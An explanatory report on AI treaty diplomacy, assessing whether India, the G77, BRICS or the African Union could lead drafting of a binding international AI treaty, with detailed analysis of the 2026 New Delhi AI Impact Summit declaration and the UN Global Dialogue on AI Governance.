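# India and Global South states as potential leaders of AI treaty drafting

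## What does leading the drafting of a treaty involve, and where do AI talks stand?

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that ratify it under international law, while a declaration is not legally binding. Governments have signed many declarations on artificial intelligence in recent years but very few treaties. The broadest treaty is a 2024 convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states. The United Nations, which has 193 members, has not opened negotiations on a general AI treaty, and it is unclear who would write the first draft if it did.

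The Global South, a political name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific, is one possible leader. Companies in the United States and China build most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Most developing countries are customers for these models, so their governments talk a good deal about access, meaning the ability to use models, computing power, data and chips on affordable terms. They also ask for capacity-building, which is help in acquiring the skills, institutions and infrastructure to build, use and regulate AI. Some also want benefit-sharing, a rule that passes part of the gains from AI to countries that did not develop it. If these governments drafted a treaty, they would probably start from these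 demands.

### How states make a treaty

Most UN treaties begin with a General Assembly resolution called the negotiating mandate. It sets the subject of the talks, the forum and often how negotiators will make decisions. Negotiators have to address access to computing power, for example, if the mandate names it. If the mandate names only safety testing, a delegation that raises computing power two years later will be told that it is out of scope. Most Assembly resolutions need only a simple majority, so a large coalition can open talks over the objections of powerful states.

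The Assembly then creates a negotiating committee, usually open to every member, and the delegates elect a chair and several vice-chairs from different regions. All delegations are formally equal, but a rich country can send lawyers and engineers to every parallel session, while a small island state sends one diplomat to cover all of them. This is a large part of why developing countries negotiate in groups, so that one spokesperson can present a shared position in each session.

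The chair and the UN secretariat write the first full text, called the zero draft, from proposals that states submit. This draft shapes the final treaty because its provisions stay in unless someone works to remove them, while adding a new one requires a sponsor, wording and allies. States with good lawyers often supply whole articles before the draft is written.

Delegates then go slowly through the draft line by line, putting square brackets around words they have not agreed on. A sentence on access to chips might contain both "shall" and "should", each in its own brackets, with another pair around the whole sentence because one delegation wants it deleted. Any delegation can add brackets, so a determined minority has great power at this stage. Delegations also do much of their trading between unrelated demands here.

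A treaty text can be adopted by consensus or by vote. Under consensus, it passes if no state formally objects, which gives every state nearly a veto. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, a conference adopts a text by two-thirds of the states present and voting unless it chooses another rule. The Group of 77 and China (G77), the main coalition of developing countries, has more than 130 members and could barely reach two-thirds alone if all its members voted together. It could not adopt a text alone under consensus, so the voting rule in the mandate matters to it as much as the list of topics.

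After a treaty's text is adopted, each government still has to sign and then ratify it, usually with its parliament's approval. The treaty enters into force once enough states have done so, and it binds only the states that ratify it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 had problems at almost all of these stages. After two years of talks in Geneva, the text was still full of brackets, so the Dutch chair, Jaap Ramaker, proposed his own clean text. India blocked its adoption, which required consensus. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states, including India, have ratified it, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

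### Three ways to lead

Leading the drafting of a treaty can mean setting the agenda, writing the text or persuading the states that matter to join. One country or coalition rarely manages all three. In 1996 a Dutch diplomat drafted the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and Australia secured the votes to adopt it, but neither could persuade India to join.

States set the agenda mostly before talks begin. They repeat a demand in speeches, declarations and joint positions until it looks like a normal part of the subject, then write it into the mandate. This takes few resources and suits large coalitions. The timing is favourable for AI. Speakers raised the subject in 128 of 194 statements at the Assembly's General Debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the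 Security Council* (2026). Equitable access was among the most common themes.

A state leads the drafting of a treaty by chairing the committee, or by proposing a text so complete that everyone else works from it. This takes a small expert team, several years of attention and the trust of opponents. Chairing has a drawback for a state with strong demands of its own. Because a chair has to look fair, the state gives up some of its freedom to fight for particular articles and must rely on allies to do it.

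The hardest part is bringing in the states that matter, and which states matter depends on the article. Duties aimed at severe harm from frontier AI, such as testing or capability limits, achieve little unless the United States and China accept them. The American science adviser told the Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Articles on money or technology transfer need the countries that would pay. Schwab and colleagues judge that jurisdictions without a frontier developer cannot, on their own, author binding treaties that constrain the frontier laboratories, though they can build the operational machinery around them. That is a fair judgment about any single government, but it applies less to a bloc of a hundred or more, and less still to a treaty that is mainly about capacity.

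### The candidates

India is the world's most populous state and belongs to both the G77 and BRICS. It hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, which produced the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact. It is the only one of the four candidates that is a single state, so it could chair negotiations or propose a draft without first agreeing on a position with dozens of partners.

The G77, founded in 1964, negotiates as a bloc on most UN business. Its chair changes every year, and Uruguay spoke for it on AI in 2026. The group has many votes but only a small secretariat, and its members must agree on a position before anyone can speak for them, so its positions tend to be firm on principles but short on detail.

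BRICS began with Brazil, Russia, India and China, later added South Africa, and has since admitted Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. Its leaders adopted their own New Delhi Declaration (the BRICS declaration) on 12 September 2026. China, a full member, is a frontier AI power. BRICS does not normally negotiate as a bloc at the UN.

The African Union has 55 member states. The 54 that belong to the UN act there as the African Group, often on positions they have already agreed in the Union. They hold 28 per cent of the votes in the General Assembly.

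### Where AI talks stand in December 2026

The closest thing to UN treaty talks on AI is a discussion about weapons. A group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is discussing a binding instrument on autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, 2026). The talks do not cover civilian AI.

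The main binding treaty on civilian AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. A framework convention sets aims, institutions and general duties and leaves detailed obligations to later protocols. This one requires its parties to keep the use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It binds the states that ratify it, whether or not they are in Europe, but it sets no duties specific to general-purpose AI, so a party can comply without imposing any specific requirements on companies that train frontier models.

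Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in negotiating its AI treaty, according to Schwab and colleagues. Five were Latin American and the rest were high-income countries. No African, South Asian or Southeast Asian state took part. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, after the text had been adopted and opened for signature. African and South Asian governments can now seek to join the treaty, but other states chose its wording.

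International responses to AI remain "overwhelmingly non-binding" (Chesterman, 2026, *Architecture Without an Architect?*), and few are global. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred other states were party to none.

The General Assembly, where every member state has a say, adopted two resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States led the drafting of the first, in March, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China led the second, in July, on capacity-building. Neither is binding, since Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. Although both texts were about development, the two frontier AI powers led the drafting.

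In September 2024 UN members also agreed to the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding set of commitments on digital technology that included a promise to hold a global dialogue on AI governance. They settled the dialogue's terms in August 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. The same process created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa.

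The Panel presented a preliminary report in July 2026. Its members warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users, according to UNOG Newsroom's *AI Governance*. They also documented how few countries hold the computing power, data and talent behind the leading systems. Governments can cite the warning to argue for safety rules, or the concentration of resources to argue for access to AI. Bengio told delegates that the report makes no specific policy recommendations and that making them was the delegates' job.

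Those delegates were attending the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, not negotiation. The United Nations describes its purpose as discussing cooperation and sharing best practices and lessons learned. The forum has no legal authority to turn its discussions into rules, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

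The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, as co-chairs, wrote a zero draft of the meeting's themes and structure, which they discussed at an event held by KAS, a German political foundation. On 8 September they released an 18-page summary of the results. A developing country has therefore already co-drafted documents in a universal AI process, though only an agenda and a report.

UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a notice from the UN's digital technology office, sets out the four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence":

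- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and closing them takes sustained investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life cycle of an AI system.
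- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work on it together.

The first two points are close to what developing countries have been asking for, but the third looks weaker. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared the written statements and found no mention of human rights in those of the G77, Türkiye or Japan. Uruguay invoked human rights law when it spoke for itself but left it out when it spoke for the G77, as can happen to demands within a coalition. The article identifies universal access to AI, together with the capability to govern it, as the only recurring theme that could produce real commitments.

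A treaty is not among the four areas, and the co-chairs recorded that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The United Nations' transcript of the first day, *Setting the Scene*, includes speeches by 29 governments and groups, none of which asked to open treaty talks. A few came close, but none of them named a forum, a date or a mandate. Luxembourg's prime minister said that states must be ready to set binding international rules wherever voluntary principles fall short, and gave military AI as the example. Georgia's president wanted a "robust international legal architecture". Eswatini's prime minister called for frameworks enforceable both at home and across borders, and Algeria's minister spoke of a "just, responsible global agreement".

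The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* shows that the governments that opened the second day's plenary, from Germany to Rwanda, did not ask for a treaty either. Indonesia's minister called for access to computing resources and voluntary financing, and closed with the principle of "capacity before compliance". A government that holds this principle could want a treaty on capacity while resisting one on safety. Not asking for a treaty is also weak evidence of opposing one, because speakers had only three to five minutes, under a title about harnessing the benefits of AI, in a forum that cannot grant a mandate.

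The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. They have a heavier task than their predecessors because they must hold consultations among governments to agree "common understandings" on priority areas. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that these will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The Stack, a technology news site, reported signs in July that UN leaders would press the May meeting to start considering a treaty. This is thin evidence, and the General Assembly would make the decision. But the common understandings will be the first text on AI governance that all UN members have to agree on in this process, and Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state of roughly 50,000 people,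 will help draft it.

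## What did India's AI Impact Summit agree, and was it a step towards a treaty?

India has already drafted one text on AI that the United States, China and every member of the European Union accepted. It came out of the AI Impact Summit of February 2026, the fourth in a series that began with a British summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris. It was the first of these summits held in the Global South. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, reports that about 600,000 people attended, including 22 heads of state or government.

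The governments that endorsed the AI summit declaration took on no legal duties and did not agree to negotiate any, so it was a small step towards a treaty. The declaration is more useful as evidence of what wording on access the United States and China will both accept, and of what India left out of the text they endorsed.

### India's aim: a "global AI commons"

Shortly before the summit, the Financial Times reported that India would seek international agreement on a "global AI commons". Abhishek Singh, who runs the Indian government's AI programme, defined this as "a repository of use cases for AI in key sectors", with priority for education, health and agriculture, according to The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit, India pushes for a "Global AI Commons"*. His definition is narrower than the term allows, since a commons is usually a resource that a community shares and manages together,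 and could have included models, data or computing power. Jibu Elias, a researcher who has worked with the Indian government, interpreted the commons much more broadly, as a way to argue that basic AI capabilities, data sets, standards and safety norms should not become the private infrastructure of a few companies.

These two versions would lead to very different treaties. A repository of examples needs only a website and an editor, but a commons of models and standards would need licences, funding and obligations on the countries where the developers are based. A treaty on access would have to contain roughly the same things.

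The summit delivered Singh's version, and by that modest standard India got what it wanted. The Global AI Impact Commons opened with more than 80 "impact stories" from over 30 countries, according to The Tribune's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with landmark global declarations* (2026). NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* (2026) describes the outcome as very close to the plans the broadcaster had reported beforehand. However, the summit's main diplomatic product was another high-level political statement, which is harder to reconcile with the official pitch. The Embassy of India, São Tomé, had advertised a move from "high-level political statements to demonstrable impact and tangible progress".

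### Seven pillars and their instruments

The declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published in full, is less than a thousand words long. It has a short passage for each of seven pillars, which India called chakras. Each pillar had a working group, and more than 100 countries took part in the groups, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a government briefing. The groups produced the charters, platforms and principles that the declaration refers to.

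Those references use the verbs "takes note of" and "recognize", neither of which commits a government to anything. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that "takes note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. "Recognize" is slightly more favourable, because a government that recognises something at least accepts that it exists or is true. The declaration never uses "shall" or "undertake", the usual verbs for treaty duties.

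| Pillar | Instrument | What it asks, and of whom | What the endorsers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Governments promote access to basic AI resources and support local innovation, within their own laws | Take note |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | Countries share successful uses of AI and copy those of others | Take note |
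| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note | Anyone may use and adapt a shared stock of tools, benchmarks and best practices | Recognize its development |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Research institutions that choose to join pool their AI capabilities | Take note |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform without a name | Participants exchange lessons on spreading AI | Take note of its development |
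| Human capital | Guiding principles for reskilling, and a workforce playbook | Governments prepare workers for an economy with AI | Take note |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles on resilient and efficient AI, and an infrastructure playbook | Governments work towards AI systems that use less energy | Recognize that the principles "would guide us"; take note of the playbook |

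The Charter comes closest to what developing countries have been demanding. In the passage that introduces it, the declaration's endorsers recognise the importance of making AI resources more affordable and accessible, so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy AI". The word "develop" matters because it covers building AI as well as buying it. The Charter is non-binding, but governments had to support it separately, and few did. The Tribune, using figures from India's IT ministry, reported 22 supporting countries on 2 March. By the end of April, Singh and colleagues counted 25 countries and organisations, about a quarter of the number that endorsed the declaration, which took note of the Charter.

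The security pillar was renamed late in the process. The working group was still called "Safe and Trusted AI" in the government briefing of 8 February, but the declaration uses the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". Singh and colleagues recount that the group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared repository for testing and evaluating AI systems in the Global South. This seems to have become the Trusted AI Commons in the declaration. The same passage recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks", but does not specify which policies would be appropriate.

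The unnamed platform is probably the Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI. In a May 2026 policy brief, the South Centre, a Geneva think tank that belongs to developing-country governments, lists it among the summit's proposals. The alliance aims to widen participation across languages, abilities, genders and regions.

Endorsers made their strongest commitment on the efficiency principles, which they accept as a guide for themselves. India is a good test of how much the principles guide decisions. Companies announced large data centres there at the summit, with Reliance Industries pledging $110 billion over seven years and Adani Enterprises $100 billion by 2035. Singh and colleagues cite estimates that Indian data centres will raise their water use from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030, and most of them are in cities already short of water. India has no national policy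 on building or running data centres, and its 2023 guidelines on their energy use are advisory, so it can endorse the principles and approve all of these projects without breaking any rule.

### What the text leaves out

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration and "non-binding" three times. The terms "risk", "frontier", "treaty", "safety", "human rights", "United Nations", "Global South" and "developing countries" do not appear. The declaration contains no sum of money or deadline, and it assigns no institution to check progress. At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries, but the declaration contains nothing about this proposal.

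The statement from the previous summit, in Paris, mentions the General Assembly's resolutions on AI and the Global Digital Compact, in the version posted by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). Its supporters wanted to avoid market concentration, respect human rights law and help developing countries build AI capacity. They also promised to keep addressing the risks AI poses to the integrity of information. It is rather odd that the New Delhi statement, unlike the Paris one, never mentions developing countries.

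References to AI safety in the summit texts had been declining before New Delhi. Singh and colleagues counted 15 in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's.

India plausibly accepted a thinner text to win over the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris. Britain also refused in Paris and signed in New Delhi, but wording alone does not explain its change. Britain had complained that the Paris statement was unclear on global governance and too weak on national security, and the New Delhi text has less on global governance and nothing explicit on national security. Britain may have been following Washington, pleasing India, or both.

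Leaders had little to do with the drafting. Officials in Brussels circulated a revised draft on 10 February, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It matches the final version almost word for word, apart from small corrections of grammar and spelling. James Görgen, a public policy specialist, writes in CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India* that Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was reluctant to endorse a text without references to multilateralism and the United Nations, and that Brazil did so only at the last minute. If that account is right, the largest country in Latin America objected to the central omission and India's text did not change. This was efficient chairmanship, but by the time leaders arrived, their governments could only endorse the text or stay out, which is very different from negotiating a treaty.

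### Who endorsed it

The official count of countries and organisations endorsing the New Delhi Declaration was 88 on 21 February, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) breaks this down into 86 countries and two organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 on 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). By 2 March the total was 92. The addition appears to have been Colombia, judging from an earlier list of 89 in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

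The foreign ministry's list of 92 endorsers consists of 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor regions. China, Russia and all of the G7, including the United States and Britain, are on it. China endorsed even though one participant, in the DeepLearning.AI article *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, described its presence at the summit as "almost nonexistent" because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year.

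Although India presented the declaration as the voice of the Global South, most of the countries that did not endorse it are in the developing world. South Africa, Nigeria, Pakistan, Argentina, Türkiye, Viet Nam and Uruguay, the G77's spokesman on AI, are all missing, even after four late additions. South Africa is the only BRICS member absent. All 27 members of the European Union endorsed the declaration, compared with 12 of the 54 African states and about 40 of the more than 130 members of the G77.

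The absences were not necessarily all protests. The ministry's list gives no reasons, and small governments often miss these texts because nobody in the capital had time to clear them. But South Africa, Nigeria, Uruguay and the African Union Commission had all signed the Paris statement a year earlier, so they can evidently clear a summit text when they want to. Whatever the reasons, India has not yet shown that it can bring most of the G77 to a non-binding text, as it can with rich countries and rival powers. It would need the G77's votes to win a negotiating mandate in the General Assembly.

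### What the companies promised

Thirteen AI developers made their own promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket among the participants. Singh and colleagues also list Amazon.

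The companies pledged to analyse how people use their systems and publish the results in anonymous, aggregated form, so that governments can judge the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. They also pledged to test their models better in languages and cultures that current evaluations neglect. Digital Watch's *Global South at the heart of India AI plan* (2026) explains that this means building new data sets and benchmarks.

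Both pledges would be useful to a developing country. A labour ministry in Nairobi has no other way of finding out how Kenyans use ChatGPT, and a health ministry needs to know whether a model works in Hausa before using it in that language. But the companies choose what to publish and which languages to test. According to the South Centre, the companies are supposed to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process framework. The G7 developed that framework, and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, runs it. Like the pledges, the framework is voluntary, so a company that neglects its pledges does not have to report on them.

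Despite their title, the two New Delhi commitments deal with usage and language, not severe harm from frontier AI. By contrast, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to at the 2024 Seoul summit, required them to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable.

Opinions of the commitments varied, according to Nolan's (2026) Fortune article, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would begin a process leading to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said that participants had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome.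 The commitments contain no mechanism for reaching the binding agreements Russell hopes for, since they set no date for a review and include no plan to turn the pledges into law.

### Was breadth worth the price?

Görgen's criticism goes furthest. The declaration does not provide for technology transfer, compulsory licensing of models or regulation of the largest companies, and it does not stop firms extracting data from developing countries without paying for it. Görgen also objects to its "multistakeholder" approach, in which companies and other private bodies share in governance with states, because those with more money would have more influence and the formal equality of states would matter little. The Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) welcomes this approach, arguing that everyone affected by a general-purpose technology should have some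 role in shaping it.

Ramya Chandrasekhar and Renata Ávila, who work on open-source technology, point out in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future* (2026) that the declaration mentions open-source AI only "where appropriate" and commits nobody to fund or maintain it. Recent trade agreements, including one between the United States and India, are much more definite. Chandrasekhar and Ávila say these agreements oblige governments to let data flow freely and to protect trade secrets, with no real commitment to transfer technology. If so, some developing countries are accepting firm obligations that favour AI exporters while the promises of access remain weak. A later treaty on access would have to work around or override those obligations.

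India's own diplomacy that week drew similar comments. On 20 February it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supply chains for chips and AI. Görgen contrasts the summit declaration, which everyone could sign, with the small club that will get preferential help in buying advanced American chips. Pax Silica is also a declaration, so the two differ less in legal force than in what members receive, which is access to chips under Pax Silica and case studies under the summit declaration.

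Defenders of the summit say its breadth has value in itself. Singh and colleagues argue that it proved a Global South country can set the terms of a major technology negotiation and win broad agreement to them. They think the shift towards development will be hard to reverse. The South Centre sees the declaration as a list of priorities that governments can refine at the United Nations. Both have reasons to judge the summit favourably, since Carnegie India was a partner of the working group behind the Global AI Impact Commons and the South Centre exists to advance developing countries' interests.

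The claim about terms seems too strong, because governments readily endorse texts that require little of them, and this one required almost nothing. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the American endorsement as a possible sign of openness to voluntary cooperation, alongside continued opposition to binding rules and new institutions. On that reading, the summit text was the most that the United States would accept in February 2026, and it was well short of a treaty.

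A better argument for the declaration is that it gives future negotiators "agreed language", meaning phrases that governments have already accepted. Diplomats like to reuse such phrases because a delegation looks foolish objecting to words it has endorsed. If treaty talks ever opened, a G77 negotiator could propose a preamble on "enabling all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI" and remind the American delegate that the United States endorsed it in New Delhi. That is a real but small gain, and the American delegate could reply that the declaration also uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

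Non-binding declarations have sometimes become treaties quickly. In 1963 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration of legal principles for outer space, and within four years most of its content was in the Outer Space Treaty. But the 1963 declaration already contained rules, and lawyers only had to make them binding. For example, no state could claim the Moon as its territory, and a state that launched a rocket was liable for the damage it caused. The AI summit declaration contains no rules to make binding. Treaty drafters would first have to decide who must provide access, to what, and at whose expense.

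### Carrying the instruments out

The Global AI Impact Commons was working from the start. Each entry follows a standard format and records a project's results, its partners and the money, technology and staff that another country would need to copy it. This gives ministries modest help in deciding what to buy. One entry covers Adalat AI, a system for courts. According to its entry, the system needs few resources and suits countries that share India's common law tradition. Projects in Africa are now piloting it.

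The Commons' future was less certain at the end of April. Singh and colleagues warned that it would become an unreliable archive without constant editing, a permanent institution and stable funding. They also suggested adding failures, since a collection of only successes is a poor guide to what will work. They helped build the Commons, so their doubts deserve some weight. Chandrasekhar and Ávila add that a repository becomes a commons only when its contributors have a say in how it is run and get some of the value back.

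In March, work was under way on a second version of the Hiroshima reporting framework for companies, according to Brookings. The South Centre's brief in May proposed feeding the summit's outcomes into the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, which would give them a more permanent forum. The UN route matters more now because India no longer controls the summit series. Switzerland hosts the next summit in Geneva in 2027 and will prepare its draft. Singh and colleagues would like it to consider an international laboratory, modelled on the physics centre CERN, that could audit AI models for countries that cannot do so themselves.

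## Does India want a treaty, and could it lead one?

As of early December 2026, no Indian minister or diplomat seems to have publicly called for a binding treaty on AI, whether at the AI summit, in Geneva or in the General Assembly. Indian officials ask for a larger role in making the rules, help building capacity and the freedom to build their own models. A treaty could provide all three, so India may come to want one, but someone would have to persuade it.

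Prime Minister Narendra Modi came closest to proposing a treaty in November 2025, when he called for a "global compact" on AI at the G20 summit in Johannesburg. It would require human oversight and prohibit the use of AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. Treaties commonly include such prohibitions, but a "compact" at the UN is usually non-binding, as the Global Digital Compact is. The declaration that India drafted for its own summit three months later contained no prohibitions.

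### What Indian ministers have said

Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, spoke for India at the Geneva Dialogue on 7 July 2026. He called the UN the appropriate platform for building consensus on AI governance, according to ANI's *India Urges Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Global Dialogue in Geneva* (2026). This was a warmer view of the UN than India had shown in February, when its summit text left the UN out. Singh also described the Dialogue as "a deciding forum", although it has no power to make decisions.

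ANI and IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) both report that Singh spoke of consensus. Under consensus, India can block a treaty text it dislikes, as it did with the test-ban treaty in 1996. A government that wanted a treaty soon, over American objections, would seek a vote instead.

Singh named human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse as the foundations of AI governance. He then said that for the Global South to take part meaningfully, "we must first close the glaring capacity gaps". This condition, like Indonesia's "capacity before compliance", would give India a reason to delay a safety treaty until the gaps close, which could take decades.

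The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, took up the same theme in New York on 22 September, at a meeting of "like-minded" Global South countries that India convened and he chaired. He complained that the Global South sits in the "back row of decision-making", according to Prokerala's *EAM Jaishankar calls for strengthening Global South solidarity to face crises* (2026). On AI, he proposed that members share the tools and frameworks they have developed themselves. He also suggested depending less on the North for technology. For climate action, he recommended two organisations that India had launched, the International Solar Alliance and the Coalition for Disaster Resilient Infrastructure. Both help members build things without limiting what they may do, which suggests that India would design something similar for AI.

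Other leaders were asking for something more specific that week. Outlook India's *Need Greater Inclusion* (2026) reports that Finland and Norway were leading an initiative on international cooperation, and that several governments wanted common safety standards and verification for frontier AI. Jaishankar reportedly said that AI must not create new divides and that the concerns of the Global South must not be sidelined. The two agendas are compatible, but a state that hopes to write the first draft needs a position on both.

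Jaishankar's speech to the General Assembly four days later was more revealing. He said India believes each nation has the right to develop its own models and choose how to deploy them, consistent with its own goals, according to Webindia123's *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI role in human empowerment at UNGA* (2026). A negotiator could use that statement both to demand chips and training data and to oppose a limit on how capable a model may be. Jaishankar also warned that misuse of AI was sharpening bias and diluting mutual respect, but he proposed no international rule against it.

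India has faced one concrete proposal for a binding AI instrument, on autonomous weapons, and was reluctant to support it. In December 2023 it was one of four states to vote against a General Assembly resolution on these weapons, which 152 states supported. It preferred to keep the subject in the consensus-based talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026) reports that India told the UN in October 2026 that it was developing its own safeguards for military AI. This record doesn't suggest that India is eager for treaty limits, although military AI is a special case because India has two nuclear-armed rivals on its borders.

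### A change of mind at home

Until recently, India also preferred to avoid new AI laws at home. The IT ministry's AI Governance Guidelines of 5 November 2025 relied on existing laws and favoured voluntary measures over new legislation. In December 2025 the government told the upper house of parliament that India did not need a single law across all sectors at that stage, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). A government with that view has little reason to accept a treaty that would oblige it to pass such a law.

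Ministers have been more willing to impose binding rules on companies where they see a specific harm. Since February 2026, online platforms have had to take down AI-generated content within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

In October 2026 the government changed its position. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said on 8 October that it was time for a regulatory framework and promised a consultation paper within a month. Two weeks later he said the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" that requires legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). The paper was late by 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced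 AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Officials may be widening the paper to cover frontier AI, or they may just be struggling to keep up.

The change removes one obstacle to a treaty, since a state that regulates its own companies has an interest in seeing others do the same. The European Union has behaved this way for years. But the topics Vaishnaw announced mostly concerned harms from everyday use, such as deepfakes, psychological disorders and cybersecurity. He also said that industry "has to take the primary responsibility" and that law alone cannot regulate AI. A treaty position built on this would resemble Modi's compact, with bans on misuse and little about how companies develop frontier models.

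In October, Vaishnaw made one international proposal, urging the countries with the top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology, according to EconoTimes. Indian ministers count India in that group, and a Stanford University index placed it third in 2025. Vaishnaw's proposal is the closest any Indian minister has come to calling for common testing of AI systems, but it would leave out nearly all of the countries that Jaishankar had addressed in New York a month earlier.

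### Pax Silica: a bridge to Washington?

On 20 February 2026, India became the twelfth member of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain alliance whose scope ranges from critical minerals and energy to data centres and logistics. On the same occasion, India and the United States signed an AI Opportunity Partnership, with the heads of Google and OpenAI present. Jacob Helberg, who signed for the United States, has said that the coalition "is not about China, but about America".

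James Görgen, the Brazilian policy specialist who criticised the summit declaration, does not believe this. He argues in CircleID that a scheme of export controls, coordinated subsidies and less reliance on Chinese manufacturing is obviously directed against China. Because India is a BRICS member and chaired the group in 2026, he sees its accession as a formal alignment with Washington's technology bloc and a waste of the standing it had as host.

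Membership creates a problem for a state that wants to lead on access. Suppose the G77 proposed an article obliging chip-producing states to sell to every party on equal terms. India would already have preferential help from American diplomats in buying chips, so it would gain less from the article than Kenya or Bolivia would. Washington could also withdraw that help if India pressed too hard. Other delegations would notice both points. China would probably be the first to do so, and it has its own organisation to promote, WAICO, which India has not joined.

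But Görgen overstates how unusual India's choice was. Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, all members of the G77, had also joined Pax Silica, and the Emirates belong to BRICS as well. Pax Silica rests on a political declaration, so India broke no promise by joining and gave up no legal right to argue for equal access at the UN. Any treaty with frontier-risk provisions also needs American consent, which is very hard to get, so a coalition of a hundred developing countries would benefit from having one member with access to the State Department.

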